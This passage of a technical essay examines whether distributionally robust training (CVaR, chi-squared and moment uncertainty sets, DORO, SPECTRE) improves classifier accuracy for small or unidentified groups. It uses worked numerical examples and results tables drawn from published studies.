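- chi-squared with radius r: e + √(r × e(1 − e)), or 1 if that is smaller

With an error rate of 15%, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.75, and the worst-case risk for a chi-squared radius of 0.25 is about 0.33. Both values are the same whether the errors all fall on one group or affect everybody equally. A group with 20% of the population would have an error rate of 0.75 if every error fell on it. The group guarantee is still true, but it contains no information beyond the overall error rate and the group's size.

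Rules A and B have overall error rates of 8.5% and 8.6%. At α = 0.1, the small group's share, their CVaRs are 85% and 86%, so rule A would be chosen even though it is worse for the small group. At α = 0.05 both CVaRs are 100%, and the criterion can't distinguish the rules. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers who use this criterion to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty will end up with the settings that minimise the average error.

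### How surrogate losses avoid it

The averaging argument fails when errors have different losses. With log-loss, the adversary gains more by adding weight to the worst errors, so the worst-case risk depends on the size of the classifier's errors as well as their frequency.

Randomised classifiers avoid the collapse for the same reason, because each person's expected 0-1 loss can be any number from 0 to 1. A rule with a 15% chance of error for everybody has a CVaR of 0.15 at every α, compared with 0.75 at α = 0.2 for a deterministic rule that always errs on the same 15% of people.

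Tail training can work well for an unknown minority when losses reflect distance. Duchi and Namkoong study estimating a single number for a mixture of groups under the squared error. Suppose 90% of people have values scattered around 0 and 10% have values scattered equally widely around 10. Minimising the average loss gives an estimate of 1. As α shrinks to zero, the estimate that minimises the CVaR approaches 5, midway between the groups, although the method never uses group membership.

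Hu and colleagues prove two results that limit the benefit of a surrogate loss in classification. The first is that robust training over a divergence set leads to the same decisions as average-loss training, if the classifier can treat every instance separately and is trained with unlimited data on any of the usual surrogate losses.

Suppose that 90% of applicants with the same recorded details repay and 10% default. To make the classifier predict default, the adversary would have to give the defaulters more total weight than the repayers. But the repayers would then have the higher loss, and the adversary would gain by moving weight back to them, so the prediction remains repayment. If the 10% who default are members of a minority whose details look the same as the majority's, robust training does not help them. Such training can change decisions only when the family of classifiers is limited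 or the data are finite.

The second result covers those practical conditions, for classifiers that produce a single score. Every solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss. For the chi-squared set, the steeper loss is the squared excess over η. With η = 0.5, log-losses of 0.69 and 6.9 become 0.037 and 41, so the ratio between them grows from 10 to about 1,100. A few mislabelled examples can then dominate training, and Hu and colleagues suspect this is why the method did poorly in their experiments.

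Li and colleagues object to the focus on high losses for another reason. An example with a high loss can have a gradient of zero, and giving it more weight then does not change the classifier. Their alternative gives more weight to an example if a training step on it would also reduce the losses in the tail.

### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the adversary being able to weight each case separately. They propose giving all members of a group the same weight, so that the adversary can change only the sizes of the groups. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25, the small group's share in the example of rules A and B can rise from 10% to 25%. Rule B is the better choice once that share exceeds one ninth, so the method now selects it. But developers have to group the training data, by demographic details or by something like the time and place of collection,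 and the main attraction of the divergence sets was that they didn't require this.

The moment set also constrains the weights jointly, but through the feature averages, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have different worst-case risks.

Suppose 70% of cases have a feature value of 0, 15% have 1, and 15% have 4. The average is 0.75, and λ = 0.1 allows it to rise to 0.85. One rule errs only on the cases with value 1, and another errs only on those with value 4, so both have an error rate of 15%. The two rules also have the same worst-case risk under each divergence set, 0.75 for CVaR at α = 0.2 and 0.33 for the chi-squared set with radius 0.25.

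Over the moment set, the adversary can put up to 85% of the probability on the value 1, so the first rule has a worst-case risk of 0.85. It can put only 0.85/4 ≈ 21% on the value 4, so the second rule has a worst-case risk of 0.21. Developers who compare the rules by worst-case risk would choose the second, whose errors all fall on the cases furthest from the average.

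## Does the worst case fall on minority groups?

That tendency toward errors far from the average complicates the fairness argument that Barrainkua and colleagues draw from the dual formula. They say the inner maximum finds a point with a high loss and features far from the average, and that people who fit this description usually belong to minority groups. If both statements were true, minimising the worst-case risk would improve the classifier for minorities without anyone having to record group membership. They offer no data or citation for the statement about minorities. Elsewhere they are more cautious, writing that better performance in some regions of the input space may help particular groups.

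### Errors far from the average can be cheap

This example reuses cases A, B and C, with features 0, 1 and 4 and λ = 0.1, but changes their shares to 90%, 5% and 5%. The average feature is 0.25, and the adversary can raise it to 0.35. All four classifiers in the table get A right.

| Error rate at B | Error rate at C | Average error | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
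| 0 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.0875 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 |
| 25% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.0875 |

In the top two rows, the classifier that misclassifies everyone at C again has the lower worst-case risk, because placing probability at C uses four times as much of the allowed increase in the average.

The bottom two rows are worse for people at C, because a classifier that errs on a quarter of the cases at B has the same worst-case risk whether it gets everyone at C right or everyone wrong. Errors at C affect that risk only when their rate is more than four times the rate at B. People at C have a high loss and are furthest from the average, as in Barrainkua and colleagues' description, yet in this case correcting their errors would not lower the worst-case risk that training minimizes.

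The adversary can put much more probability on a group far from the average when it can cancel the group's effect on the averages. Suppose that 5% of cases have a feature value of −4, 90% have 0 and 5% have 4, and that a classifier errs only at the two ends. The adversary can put half of the probability on each end, which keeps the average at zero and raises the risk to 1. If the developers add the square of the feature to the mapping, also with a tolerance of 0.1, its average cannot exceed 1.7. The square is 16 at both ends, so together they can have at most 10.6% of the probability, and the worst-case risk falls to 0.106. The people at the two ends are as far from the average as before, but their errors count for less because the developers added a feature.

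### Losses without an upper limit

In the original version of the example, A, B and C had shares of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the worst case put 0.6 on A, 0.4 on B and nothing on C. If C's loss rises from 1 to 5, which is the log-loss when a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.7%, C adds 1.25 units of loss for each unit of the feature average, compared with 1 for B. The worst case then puts 0.9 on A, nothing on B and 0.1 on C, for a risk of 0.5, even though B is twice as common as C in the data and the classifier always gets it wrong.

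If the loss at C were 10, the risk would be 1, and each further unit of loss would add 0.1. A classifier trained on this worst case would concentrate on C. That would be welcome if C were a neglected minority and harmful if C consisted of data-entry errors, but the calculation is the same in both cases.

The 0-1 loss prevents this switch because it never exceeds 1, well below the loss of 4 at which C would enter the worst case. Barrainkua and colleagues present the 0-1 loss as a protection against outliers. In this example it does keep outliers at C out of the worst case, but it also excludes a real minority at C.

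### Features with an upper limit

Errors at C are discounted because C has a large feature value. If the developers cap the feature at 1, B and C have the same value. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the average feature value is 0.1 and can rise to 0.2, so a classifier that always errs at B has a worst-case risk of 0.2, as does one that always errs at C. The cap therefore removes the discount on errors at C but doesn't give them priority.

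Capping the features makes an uncapped loss more dangerous. In the version with a loss of 5 at C, the cap raises the worst-case risk from 0.5 to 1.25, because probability at C now uses no more of the allowance than probability at B. Any loss above 1 at C would be enough for the worst-case distribution to put probability there. A bounded loss is therefore more important when the features are bounded, which is why it makes sense to combine Fourier features with 0-1 loss.

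Barrainkua and colleagues multiply each sine and cosine by √(2/D), where D is the number of random frequencies. With many frequencies, two people with the same label whose recorded details are a distance d apart have feature vectors whose squared distance is about

4 × (1 − exp(−σ²d²/2))

where σ sets the typical size of the frequencies. With σ = 1, the squared distance is 1.6 for people one unit apart, 3.96 for people three units apart and 4 for people ten units apart. Extreme values therefore add almost nothing beyond a certain point.

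A person is then farther from the average τ when fewer training examples with the same label lie nearby. This makes the argument about minorities more plausible than it was for raw features, because a small group with its own pattern has few such neighbours, but so does a person whose income was mistyped.

### Groups that the features miss

Training over the moment set, like training over a divergence set, cannot help a minority of defaulters whose recorded details match everyone else's. If such defaulters are 10% of 1,000 borrowers, the adversary can raise their share to 10.3% at λ0 = 0.3. Predicting repayment for everyone has the lowest possible worst-case risk until λ0 reaches about 42.

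The minority group has a loss of 1, and the worst-case distribution gives it slightly more weight than the data do, but neither fact changes the classifier.

### Who has the high losses?

The statement that high-loss, atypical people usually belong to minority groups is about the make-up of the errors, and a high error rate in a group does not settle it. Let a group with share s have error rate e, and let everyone else have error rate f. The group accounts for more than half of all errors only if

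e/f > (1 − s)/s

A group that makes up 10% of the population accounts for more than half of the errors only if its error rate is more than nine times everyone else's. For a group of 1%, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. Under Rule A, the 10% group's error rate is eight times everyone else's, so the group accounts for 47% of the errors.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured the group make-up of training errors on four datasets. They trained networks on the average loss, stopped before the networks memorised the data, and collected the training examples that the networks still got wrong. They defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under average-loss training. In one of the datasets, CivilComments, the network must classify online comments as toxic or not.

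| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Share of the worst group with wrong predictions | Worst group's share of all wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

On every dataset, the network misclassified most of the worst group, but at least four fifths of its errors were in other groups, so a typical high-loss example did not belong to the worst group. That group was still 2 to 16 times as common among the errors as in the data, so a method that reweights all errors equally gives it extra weight.

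Some of the other errors fall on examples that are uncommon in a different way. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on a water background make up about 22% of the training data but about half of the network's errors, 2.4 times their share of the data. Their background matches their label, but only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this imbalance is the reason. When they left these images out of the set that received extra weight, their method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each example in the set with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86%. The mix of groups in the set therefore mattered far more than which examples represented each group.

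### Easy minorities and hard majorities

A small group can also be easier than the rest of the data. In MultiNLI, contradictions that contain a negation word make up about 5% of the training pairs. The network's accuracy on them was 94.5%, the highest of the six groups, and their share of the errors was 0.19 times their share of the data. Putting extra weight on high losses takes weight away from a minority like this, which does little harm while the group stays easy.

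In the same dataset, the network did worse on a large group than on the smallest one. Its accuracy was 77.0% on contradictions without a negation word, which make up about 28% of the training pairs, and 80.4% on the smallest group, which makes up about 0.7% of the data. Based on the error rates and the group sizes that Sagawa and colleagues published, the three groups without negation words account for about 96% of the wrong predictions.

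Groups can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their size. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, describe one group whose labels a straight line can separate and another that needs a curved boundary. Models trained on each group separately do better on the simple group. Training one model on both groups widens this gap, an effect they call difficulty amplification. If the harder group is the majority, worst-case training will favour the majority. For example, if the error rate is 20% in a 90% majority and 2% in a 10% minority, the minority accounts for about 1% of the errors.

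The high-loss examples also change during training. Liu and colleagues tracked which examples made up the tail while a model was trained to minimise the CVaR. On Waterbirds, with α = 0.2, the tail at some points contained as little as 20% of the worst group, the same share as a random fifth of the data would contain. On CelebA, the worst group made up a slightly larger share of the tail than of the error set in the table, but the best α was only 0.0085, and the tail held just 13% of the group. On MultiNLI, the worst group received steadily less weight as training went on.

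### Label errors in the tail

Random mistakes in the recorded labels fall on groups in proportion to their size, so most are in the majority group. If 5% of the labels are wrong, rule A's apparent error rate rises from 5% to 9.5% in the majority group and from 40% to 41% in the minority group. The minority group's share of the apparent errors drops from 47% to 32%.

A mislabelled majority member also fits the fairness argument's description unusually well, with a high loss and a record far from the average. The loss is high because the classifier gives the wrong label a low probability. The record is far from the average because the usual feature mapping has a separate block for each label, and most people with similar features have the other label.

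In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much such points matter for reweighting sets. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants reoffend, using the average loss, the CVaR and the chi-squared set. Both robust methods did worse than average-loss training, and their test accuracy fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next, although their training loss fell steadily. They then trained with the average loss and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, doing this five times in total. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the robust methods became stable and accurate.

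One weakness of the experiment, which *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges in describing it, is that high-loss examples are not necessarily outliers. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss may also remove members of the small groups that robust training is meant to help. Zhai and colleagues therefore added known noise by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Average-loss training suffered only slightly, while both robust methods became much less accurate and unstable again. This shows that wrong labels can cause these problems, but not how many of the 1,000 removed examples were mislabeled.

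For the moment set with the 0-1 loss, a single wrong label has a limited effect, because its loss is at most 1 and it changes each feature average by at most 1/n of that feature's largest value. But many wrong labels together move the centre of the set. If a fifth of the bank's records had the wrong label, the recorded share of repayers would fall from 80% to 68%. This 12-point fall is six times the 2-point tolerance, so the true population would lie outside the set, and collecting more records with the same fault would not correct this.

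### Leaving out the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose a remedy called DORO, which ignores the fraction ε of the data with the highest losses and minimises the worst-case risk over the rest. In each training step, the algorithm sorts the losses in a batch, drops the highest fraction ε, and calculates the CVaR or chi-squared risk from the rest.

The example from the section on tails has losses of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3, with shares of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2. With ε = 0.1, DORO drops the 10% of cases with a loss of 3. The worst fifth of the remainder then contains the cases with a loss of 1 and some with a loss of 0.5, with a mean loss of 0.78. Dropping the 10% is an improvement if those cases were mistakes, but if they were a minority group, training now ignores that group.

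Zhai and colleagues varied ε on CelebA. As ε grew, worst-group accuracy rose, peaked at ε = 0.005, and then fell. They suspect that 0.005 is about the true noise rate in the dataset. The smallest group makes up about 0.008 of the data, so developers who set ε only slightly too high could drop a group of that size entirely. With suitable settings, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR training rose from 66.4% to 72.2%, and the standard deviation of average accuracy between passes over the data fell from 11.5 points to 4.0.

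The accompanying guarantee is weak for groups this small. Theorem 7 limits the highest group risk on clean data to the larger of two numbers. One is three times the DORO risk, and the other is

(3/α) × σ × √(ε/(1 − ε))

where σ² is a limit on the mean squared loss that must hold for every classifier under consideration. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, this comes to about 27σ. For the 0-1 loss, which never exceeds 1, the guarantee is empty unless σ is below 0.04.

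*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from data with outliers. The filter uses the current classifier's losses to decide which examples are suspect, so if the classifier is poor, the filter can discard the examples that would have corrected it. According to *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), training on divergence sets may give no robustness when small groups and outliers occur together.

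Some reliable group labels make it much easier to separate mislabelled minority examples from correctly labelled ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully checked set of examples with known groups to choose weights for the rest of the data. Nearly all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, while most correctly labelled minority examples received higher weights than the majority. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly even when 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong. Loss alone could not have separated the two kinds of minority example, because both can have high loss.

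### The artificial population

Barrainkua and colleagues support their argument with their artificial population, which has a 10% minority. Each group is split evenly between two labels, and each person has two measurements. In the majority, these are scattered around (6, 0) for one label and (2, 0) for the other, with a variance of 1. In the minority, they are scattered around (−4, 2) and (−2, 0), with a variance of 2.5.

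A rule that fits the majority splits the first measurement at 4 and misclassifies about 2.3% of the majority. It gives everyone in the minority the same label, so it misclassifies about half of them. The minority accounts for about 71% of the errors, and its misclassified members lie far from the majority members with the same label. Both parts of the argument hold in this population because of how Barrainkua and colleagues built it.

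They calculated the worst-case distribution for the overall error at λ0 = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. As expected from the argument, a larger λ0 moved the distribution further from the data and put more probability on the minority, but the effect is limited at the values used in practice. With their training set of about 560 examples, an indicator feature for the minority would limit the minority's share of the worst-case distribution to 11.3% at λ0 = 1, the largest value they tried in tuning. Fourier features constrain the share less directly.

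Even at λ0 = 5, the worst case put extra probability on many kinds of people, not only on the hardest minority examples. Barrainkua and colleagues take this as evidence that their method depends less on outliers than earlier methods do. The population is a poor test of that claim because it contains only the four clusters, with no wrong labels or corrupted records for the adversary to use.

The scale σ of the Fourier features mattered more than λ0, which made little difference once σ was well chosen. At low σ, the boundary was almost a vertical line that depended only on the first measurement, and the classifier did badly on the minority. As σ rose, the boundary depended more on the second measurement, and at very high σ it fit noise and accuracy fell for everyone. A polynomial mapping of degree 9 had better overall accuracy than the Fourier features but much lower worst-group accuracy. These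 results fit the earlier examples, in which the features determined whether the worst case could fall on a group and whether the classifier could do anything about it.

### Calculating the highest error of a group

Barrainkua and colleagues find a group's highest error rate over the moment set by solving a linear program. Let pᵢ be the probability of example i, let cᵢ be its loss if it belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢ be 1 if it belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The group's error rate is then a ratio:

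(c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ) / (e₁p₁ + … + eₙpₙ)

The adversary maximises this ratio under the usual constraints. A ratio isn't linear in p, but a change of variables makes it so. Let z be 1 divided by the group's total probability, and let qᵢ = z × pᵢ. The problem becomes

maximise c₁q₁ + … + cₙqₙ

subject to

- e₁q₁ + … + eₙqₙ = 1
- q₁ + … + qₙ = z
- z(τ − λ) ≤ q₁Φ₁ + … + qₙΦₙ ≤ z(τ + λ)

with every qᵢ between 0 and z. Everything is now linear in q and z, so a standard solver can find the answer, and dividing q by z gives back the worst-case distribution. Minimising instead of maximising gives the group's lowest error rate.

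Of the population, 85.5% are majority members that Rule A classifies correctly, 4.5% are majority members it misclassifies, 6% are minority members it classifies correctly, and 4% are minority members it misclassifies. To see what the program does with Rule A, suppose the features are indicators for these four categories, each with the same tolerance.

| Tolerance on each share | Highest error rate, large group | Highest error rate, small group |
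|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 9.4% | 80% |
| 0.06 | 11.7% | 100% |

The adversary raises the small group's error rate partly by taking probability away from the members the rule classifies correctly, who count in the denominator of that rate but not in the numerator. At a tolerance of 0.06, it can remove all of their probability, which makes the group's error rate 100% however small the group becomes.

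This explains the result at λ0 = 5, where the distribution with the highest minority error lowered the weight of every minority example except one, or nearly so. Under a randomised classifier, minority members have different probabilities of error, and the group's error rate is highest when all of its remaining probability sits on the member most likely to be misclassified. The adversary therefore lowers the other members' weights as far as it can and moves that probability to the majority, which also keeps the feature averages within their limits. The resulting population can have a smaller share of minority members than the data. This distribution also differs from the one the classifier trains against, where the minority's weight rose with λ0.

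The range between the lowest and highest error rates was wider for the minority partly because Barrainkua and colleagues calculated it from 30% of the training data, about 168 examples, of which about 17 belong to the minority. A group's share of the population also matters. In their analysis of income data, a racial group with 424 examples in Alaska had a much narrower range than any of the three groups in Hawaii, which had 414, 577 and 339. The Alaska group makes up 64% of its state's examples, while the Hawaii group with 414 makes up 31%. The range is narrower for a group with a larger share because the limits on the overall averages restrict it more. The analysis excludes groups with fewer than 40 examples.

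Changes within a minority group matter in practice. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), modest changes in how the group's examples were divided between training and testing severely degraded the performance of existing robust methods. A calculation that lets the distribution within a group vary is therefore more informative than one that changes only the group's size.

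### What the group bound leaves out

The program assigns probabilities only to the labelled examples in the data, while the dual formula takes its maximum over every possible instance with every possible label. The program's answer can therefore be lower than the highest group error over the moment set. The true error rate can exceed the program's answer even if the true distribution lies in the set.

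The gap can be large for a small group. Suppose a deterministic classifier gets all 17 minority examples right. Every cᵢ is then zero, so the program's worst-case error rate is 0% at any λ. But a classifier with a true error rate of 16% on the minority would get all 17 right about one time in twenty. For a randomised classifier, the program's worst-case error rate cannot exceed the highest probability of error among the group's observed examples.

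Mazuelas and colleagues use a theorem to justify working with a sample of instances, but that theorem doesn't cover the group program. The theorem keeps every possible label for each sampled instance and adds an error term, and the group program does neither. For the same reasons, the theorem doesn't cover the version for the overall error, which Barrainkua and colleagues obtain by setting z = 1 and counting everybody's loss.

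Extending the program to all possible cases would require deciding which unobserved people belong to the group. The moment set does not restrict membership, because the features leave it out. An adversary free to choose the members could make the group consist only of cases the classifier gets wrong. The highest error rate of a deterministic classifier would then be 100% for any group, as long as the set contains a distribution under which the classifier makes errors. The bound is informative only because the program takes group membership from the data, where a small group has few examples.

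## Does worst-case training raise accuracy for small groups?

Worst-case training can help a small group only if it produces a different classifier from average-loss training. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, studied this for a simple uncertainty set made up of known groups and their mixtures. They fitted a linear classifier to a majority and a minority that need different boundaries. Average-loss training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while minimising the highest group loss gave 83% and 82%.

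The reported average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. In a population with a 10% minority, overall accuracy would have fallen from 93.1% to 82.9%. Accuracy rose 24 points for the minority and fell 14 points for the majority, so overall accuracy improves only where the minority makes up more than about 37% of the population.

### Worst-case training as a choice of group weights

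Let C_k(w) be the average loss on group k of a classifier with parameters w. Minimising the highest group loss is the same as minimising a number L under the condition that C_k(w) ≤ L for every group. Attach a multiplier q_k ≥ 0 to each condition:

L + q₁(C₁(w) − L) + … + q_K(C_K(w) − L)

This expression has a finite minimum over L only if the multipliers add up to 1. L then cancels, which leaves q₁C₁(w) + … + q_K C_K(w), the average loss in a population where group k has share q_k. If the loss is convex in w, the classifier that worst-case training finds therefore also minimises the average loss in a population with different group sizes.

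Słowik and Bottou prove that even when losses are not convex, as with neural networks, a local minimum of the worst-case problem is a point where the gradient of some weighted average loss is zero. That point could be a local maximum of the average, but they think this rarely matters in practice, because the usual algorithms for the worst-case problem amount to minimising a carefully weighted average.

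They also prove a converse. Any classifier that minimises a weighted average of the group losses C_k(w) also minimises the highest value of C_k(w) − r_k across groups, where the constant r_k is that classifier's own loss on group k. At that classifier, every difference is zero. Any other classifier has at least as high a weighted average, so its loss is at least r_k on at least one group, and its highest difference is at least zero.

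Even ordinary average-loss training therefore solves a worst-case problem for some choice of constants. These constants determine which differences between groups developers accept, and omitting them is the same as setting them all equal.

Equal constants can be a poor choice when one group is harder to classify for reasons that training cannot change. Suppose bad cameras took the photographs of group Y, so that no classifier in the family has an error rate below 35% on Y, while the lowest achievable rate on group X is 5%. One classifier errs on 8% of X and 36% of Y, and another errs on 34% of X and 35% of Y. The second has the lower worst-group error rate, but it makes only one fewer error per hundred people in Y and 26 more per hundred in X. If r_k is set to each group's lowest achievable error rate and subtracted from its actual rate, the largest difference is 3 points for the first classifier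 and 29 for the second, so the first is preferred.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It divides the reduction in each group's risk from a baseline by the largest reduction possible for that group. Training maximises the lowest of these ratios. With a baseline error rate of 50%, the first classifier in the example achieves 93% of the possible reduction in both groups. The second achieves all of it in Y but only 36% in X.

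Słowik and Bottou draw a practical rule from the best achievable loss on each group. No classifier in the family can have a lower loss on a group than the best one for that group alone, so if those best losses are unacceptable, worst-case training is pointless and the developers need better data or a different model. This limit applies to the group's whole population. A model trained on only twenty members of a group may do worse on new members than one trained on everybody, so a poor result from training on a tiny group alone does not prove that the group's best achievable loss is high.

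### When average-loss training already does as well

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) observe in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that sophisticated models trained on average loss often do as well on the worst-off group as models trained to protect it. They prove that the two kinds of training give the worst-off group the same performance if the family of models is expressive enough and the features reveal group membership.

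If a model can lower any group's loss without raising the others, minimising the average loss also minimises every group loss, because the average is a weighted sum of the group losses. The highest group loss is then as low as it can be, whatever the weights.

If the features do not reveal the group, the two objectives can differ sharply. Suppose 90% of majority members and 10% of minority members repay, and everyone has the same recorded features. Predicting repayment for everybody gives error rates of 10% for the majority and 90% for the minority. A coin toss minimizes the higher of the two rates, at 50%. If the minority is 10% of the population, the coin toss lowers the minority's error rate from 90% to 50% but raises the overall error rate from 18% to 50%.

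Worst-case training is most promising when the groups are recognisable but the model is too simple to treat them separately, as with the linear classifier at the start of this section, because a compromise can then lose much less accuracy.

Very flexible models can make the weights irrelevant in another way. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, each gradient step from a starting point of zero adds a weighted combination of the examples' feature vectors, so the parameters are always such a combination. Only one set of parameters of this form fits every example exactly, because the difference between any two would also be a combination of the feature vectors and would predict zero for every example, so it must be zero. Training that reaches an exact fit therefore ends at the same model for any positive weights, even if the weights keep shifting towards the highest losses.

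Developers who reweight a model that can memorise its training data, like Sagawa and colleagues' networks, therefore have to stop it from fitting that data perfectly. This argument does not carry over directly to the moment set, because the adversary there can use cases outside the training data, where a perfect fit does not guarantee accuracy.

### Early tests of robust training

In their simulation of a service that retrains on its own users, Hashimoto and colleagues compared average-loss training with robust training over a chi-squared set. The best linear rule for either group was right only half the time on the other, but one compromise rule worked well for both. The minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs with average-loss training, but stayed near 80% with robust training. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, the robustly trained classifier was still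 right for 75% of its members.

They also tested text autocompletion with people. They divided 366,361 tweets into African-American English and Standard-American English using estimated demographics. They then trained simple language models, which predict each word from the one before it, with the average loss and with the robust loss. For each loss they used five mixtures, with 10% to 90% of the tweets in African-American English.

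Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype ten tweets each, with suggestions from one of the ten models. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the majority's figures fell only slightly.

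The study is unusual in measuring what users thought, but it provides little evidence about accuracy for a real group of people. The researchers assigned 50 workers to each combination of model and dialect, regardless of how the workers spoke. They estimated changes over time from a single round of answers. The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, and the workers' comments suggest this was because they valued the completion of slang more than that of common words.

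Duchi and Namkoong tested robust training on tasks including unknown subpopulations and fine-grained recognition. It improved performance on hard cases but moderately reduced average performance. They also show that protecting against larger changes in the population takes more data. With the chi-squared set, the gap to the lowest possible worst-case risk shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With the larger set for k = 1.5, the gap shrinks like 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many. They prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

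Developers who do not know the groups still have to choose a radius for the uncertainty set. Duchi and Namkoong suggest dividing the training data into several deliberately different validation sets, for example by label or by the size of the loss, and testing each candidate radius on all of them. The differences between these sets serve as a proxy for the unknown changes in the population.

A 2022 comparison by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt gave reason to doubt that tabular data need special methods. Its main finding, according to Barrainkua and colleagues, was that ensembles of decision trees trained in the ordinary way did better across subgroups than methods designed for robustness or fairness. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore include XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, in their own comparisons.

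Li and colleagues used four datasets to compare methods that need no group labels. They also included Minimax Pareto Fairness, a method by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro that uses the true groups in training. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by two attributes, such as gender and race. The table gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Adult (income) | Law School (bar exam) | COMPAS (reoffending) | CelebA (hair colour) |
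|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared set | 76.3% / 69.7% | 79.9% / 56.1% | 54.9% / 47.7% | 52.2% / 45.9% |
| CVaR | 75.1% / 69.9% | 75.0% / 57.1% | 53.4% / 48.8% | 69.0% / 64.8% |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 82.1% / 76.9% | 87.0% / 75.9% | 59.9% / 56.4% | 92.9% / 90.3% |
| Li and colleagues' gradient weights | 84.4% / 79.8% | 87.2% / 77.4% | 66.3% / 64.6% | 92.4% / 91.1% |
| Minimax Pareto Fairness (group labels) | 85.3% / 81.2% | 88.3% / 78.7% | 66.4% / 63.9% | 92.9% / 91.6% |

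The chi-squared set and CVaR rank last on both measures on every dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small value of α, between 2.7% and 9.5%, which makes CVaR train on only that fraction of the data at each step and makes the chi-squared radius very large. Blind Pareto Fairness also gives more weight to high losses but keeps a minimum weight on every other example, and it does much better. The gradient weights of Li and colleagues come close to the method that uses the group labels.

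The comparison has no row for average-loss training, so it ranks the robust methods without showing whether any of them improves on that baseline. Any improvement is uncertain on COMPAS, where ordinary logistic regression reached 66.9% overall accuracy in Barrainkua and colleagues' test, about the same as the best methods in the table.

### SPECTRE on census data

Barrainkua and colleagues' SPECTRE is a minimax risk classifier on Fourier features, and they tune its feature scale σ and λ0 without group labels. They report four versions. One is tuned for overall accuracy, one for the lowest error on the worse-classified label, and two for combinations of these criteria. One combination chooses the setting with the lowest error on the worse-classified label from among the five most accurate settings.

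Most of the evidence comes from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The two tasks are to predict whether a person has a job and whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The experiments use 20 randomly chosen states for each task and measure accuracy by racial group and by combinations of race and gender. Each result is an average over ten random splits, with 30% of the data held out for testing.

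SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy across the states and the least variation, even compared with methods that had the group labels. The table shows the seven states with published detailed results by race. Each entry gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation over the splits. The SPECTRE column uses the version tuned for overall accuracy.

| State and task | Smallest group | Logistic regression | XGBoost | SPECTRE |
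|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, employment | 1 | 75.4% / 41.9% ± 26.1 | 77.5% / 46.6% ± 26.6 | 76.0% / 66.1% ± 2.2 |
| Connecticut, employment | 8 | 77.3% / 41.2% ± 25.5 | 79.3% / 58.0% ± 12.6 | 77.5% / 62.7% ± 10.4 |
| Michigan, employment | 21 | 77.5% / 61.0% ± 2.1 | 79.5% / 65.6% ± 5.7 | 77.8% / 64.5% ± 5.5 |
| Oregon, employment | 21 | 77.3% / 67.8% ± 3.4 | 78.9% / 63.2% ± 6.5 | 77.5% / 69.9% ± 2.7 |
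| Montana, income | 3 | 76.5% / 51.0% ± 12.1 | 77.8% / 15.2% ± 30.4 | 72.9% / 62.5% ± 10.4 |
| Rhode Island, income | 1 | 78.7% / 61.9% ± 18.7 | 79.2% / 59.1% ± 29.7 | 76.8% / 73.3% ± 4.0 |
| Vermont, income | 2 | 76.4% / 38.4% ± 31.9 | 77.7% / 41.9% ± 34.3 | 75.8% / 67.1% ± 9.0 |

SPECTRE's worst-group accuracy was almost 20 points above XGBoost's in Louisiana and about level with it in Michigan. Its gains over logistic regression were larger in the states where the smallest group had fewer members. They were 3.5 points in Michigan and 2.1 in Oregon, where that group had 21 members, and 11 to 29 points in the other five states, where it had between one and eight.

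### One person can decide the result

When a group has a single member, that person is in the held-out data in about three of every ten splits, and the group's measured accuracy is then either 0% or 100%. At 0%, the worst-group accuracy for that split is also 0%. At 100%, another group determines it, so a very small group can only lower the measure.

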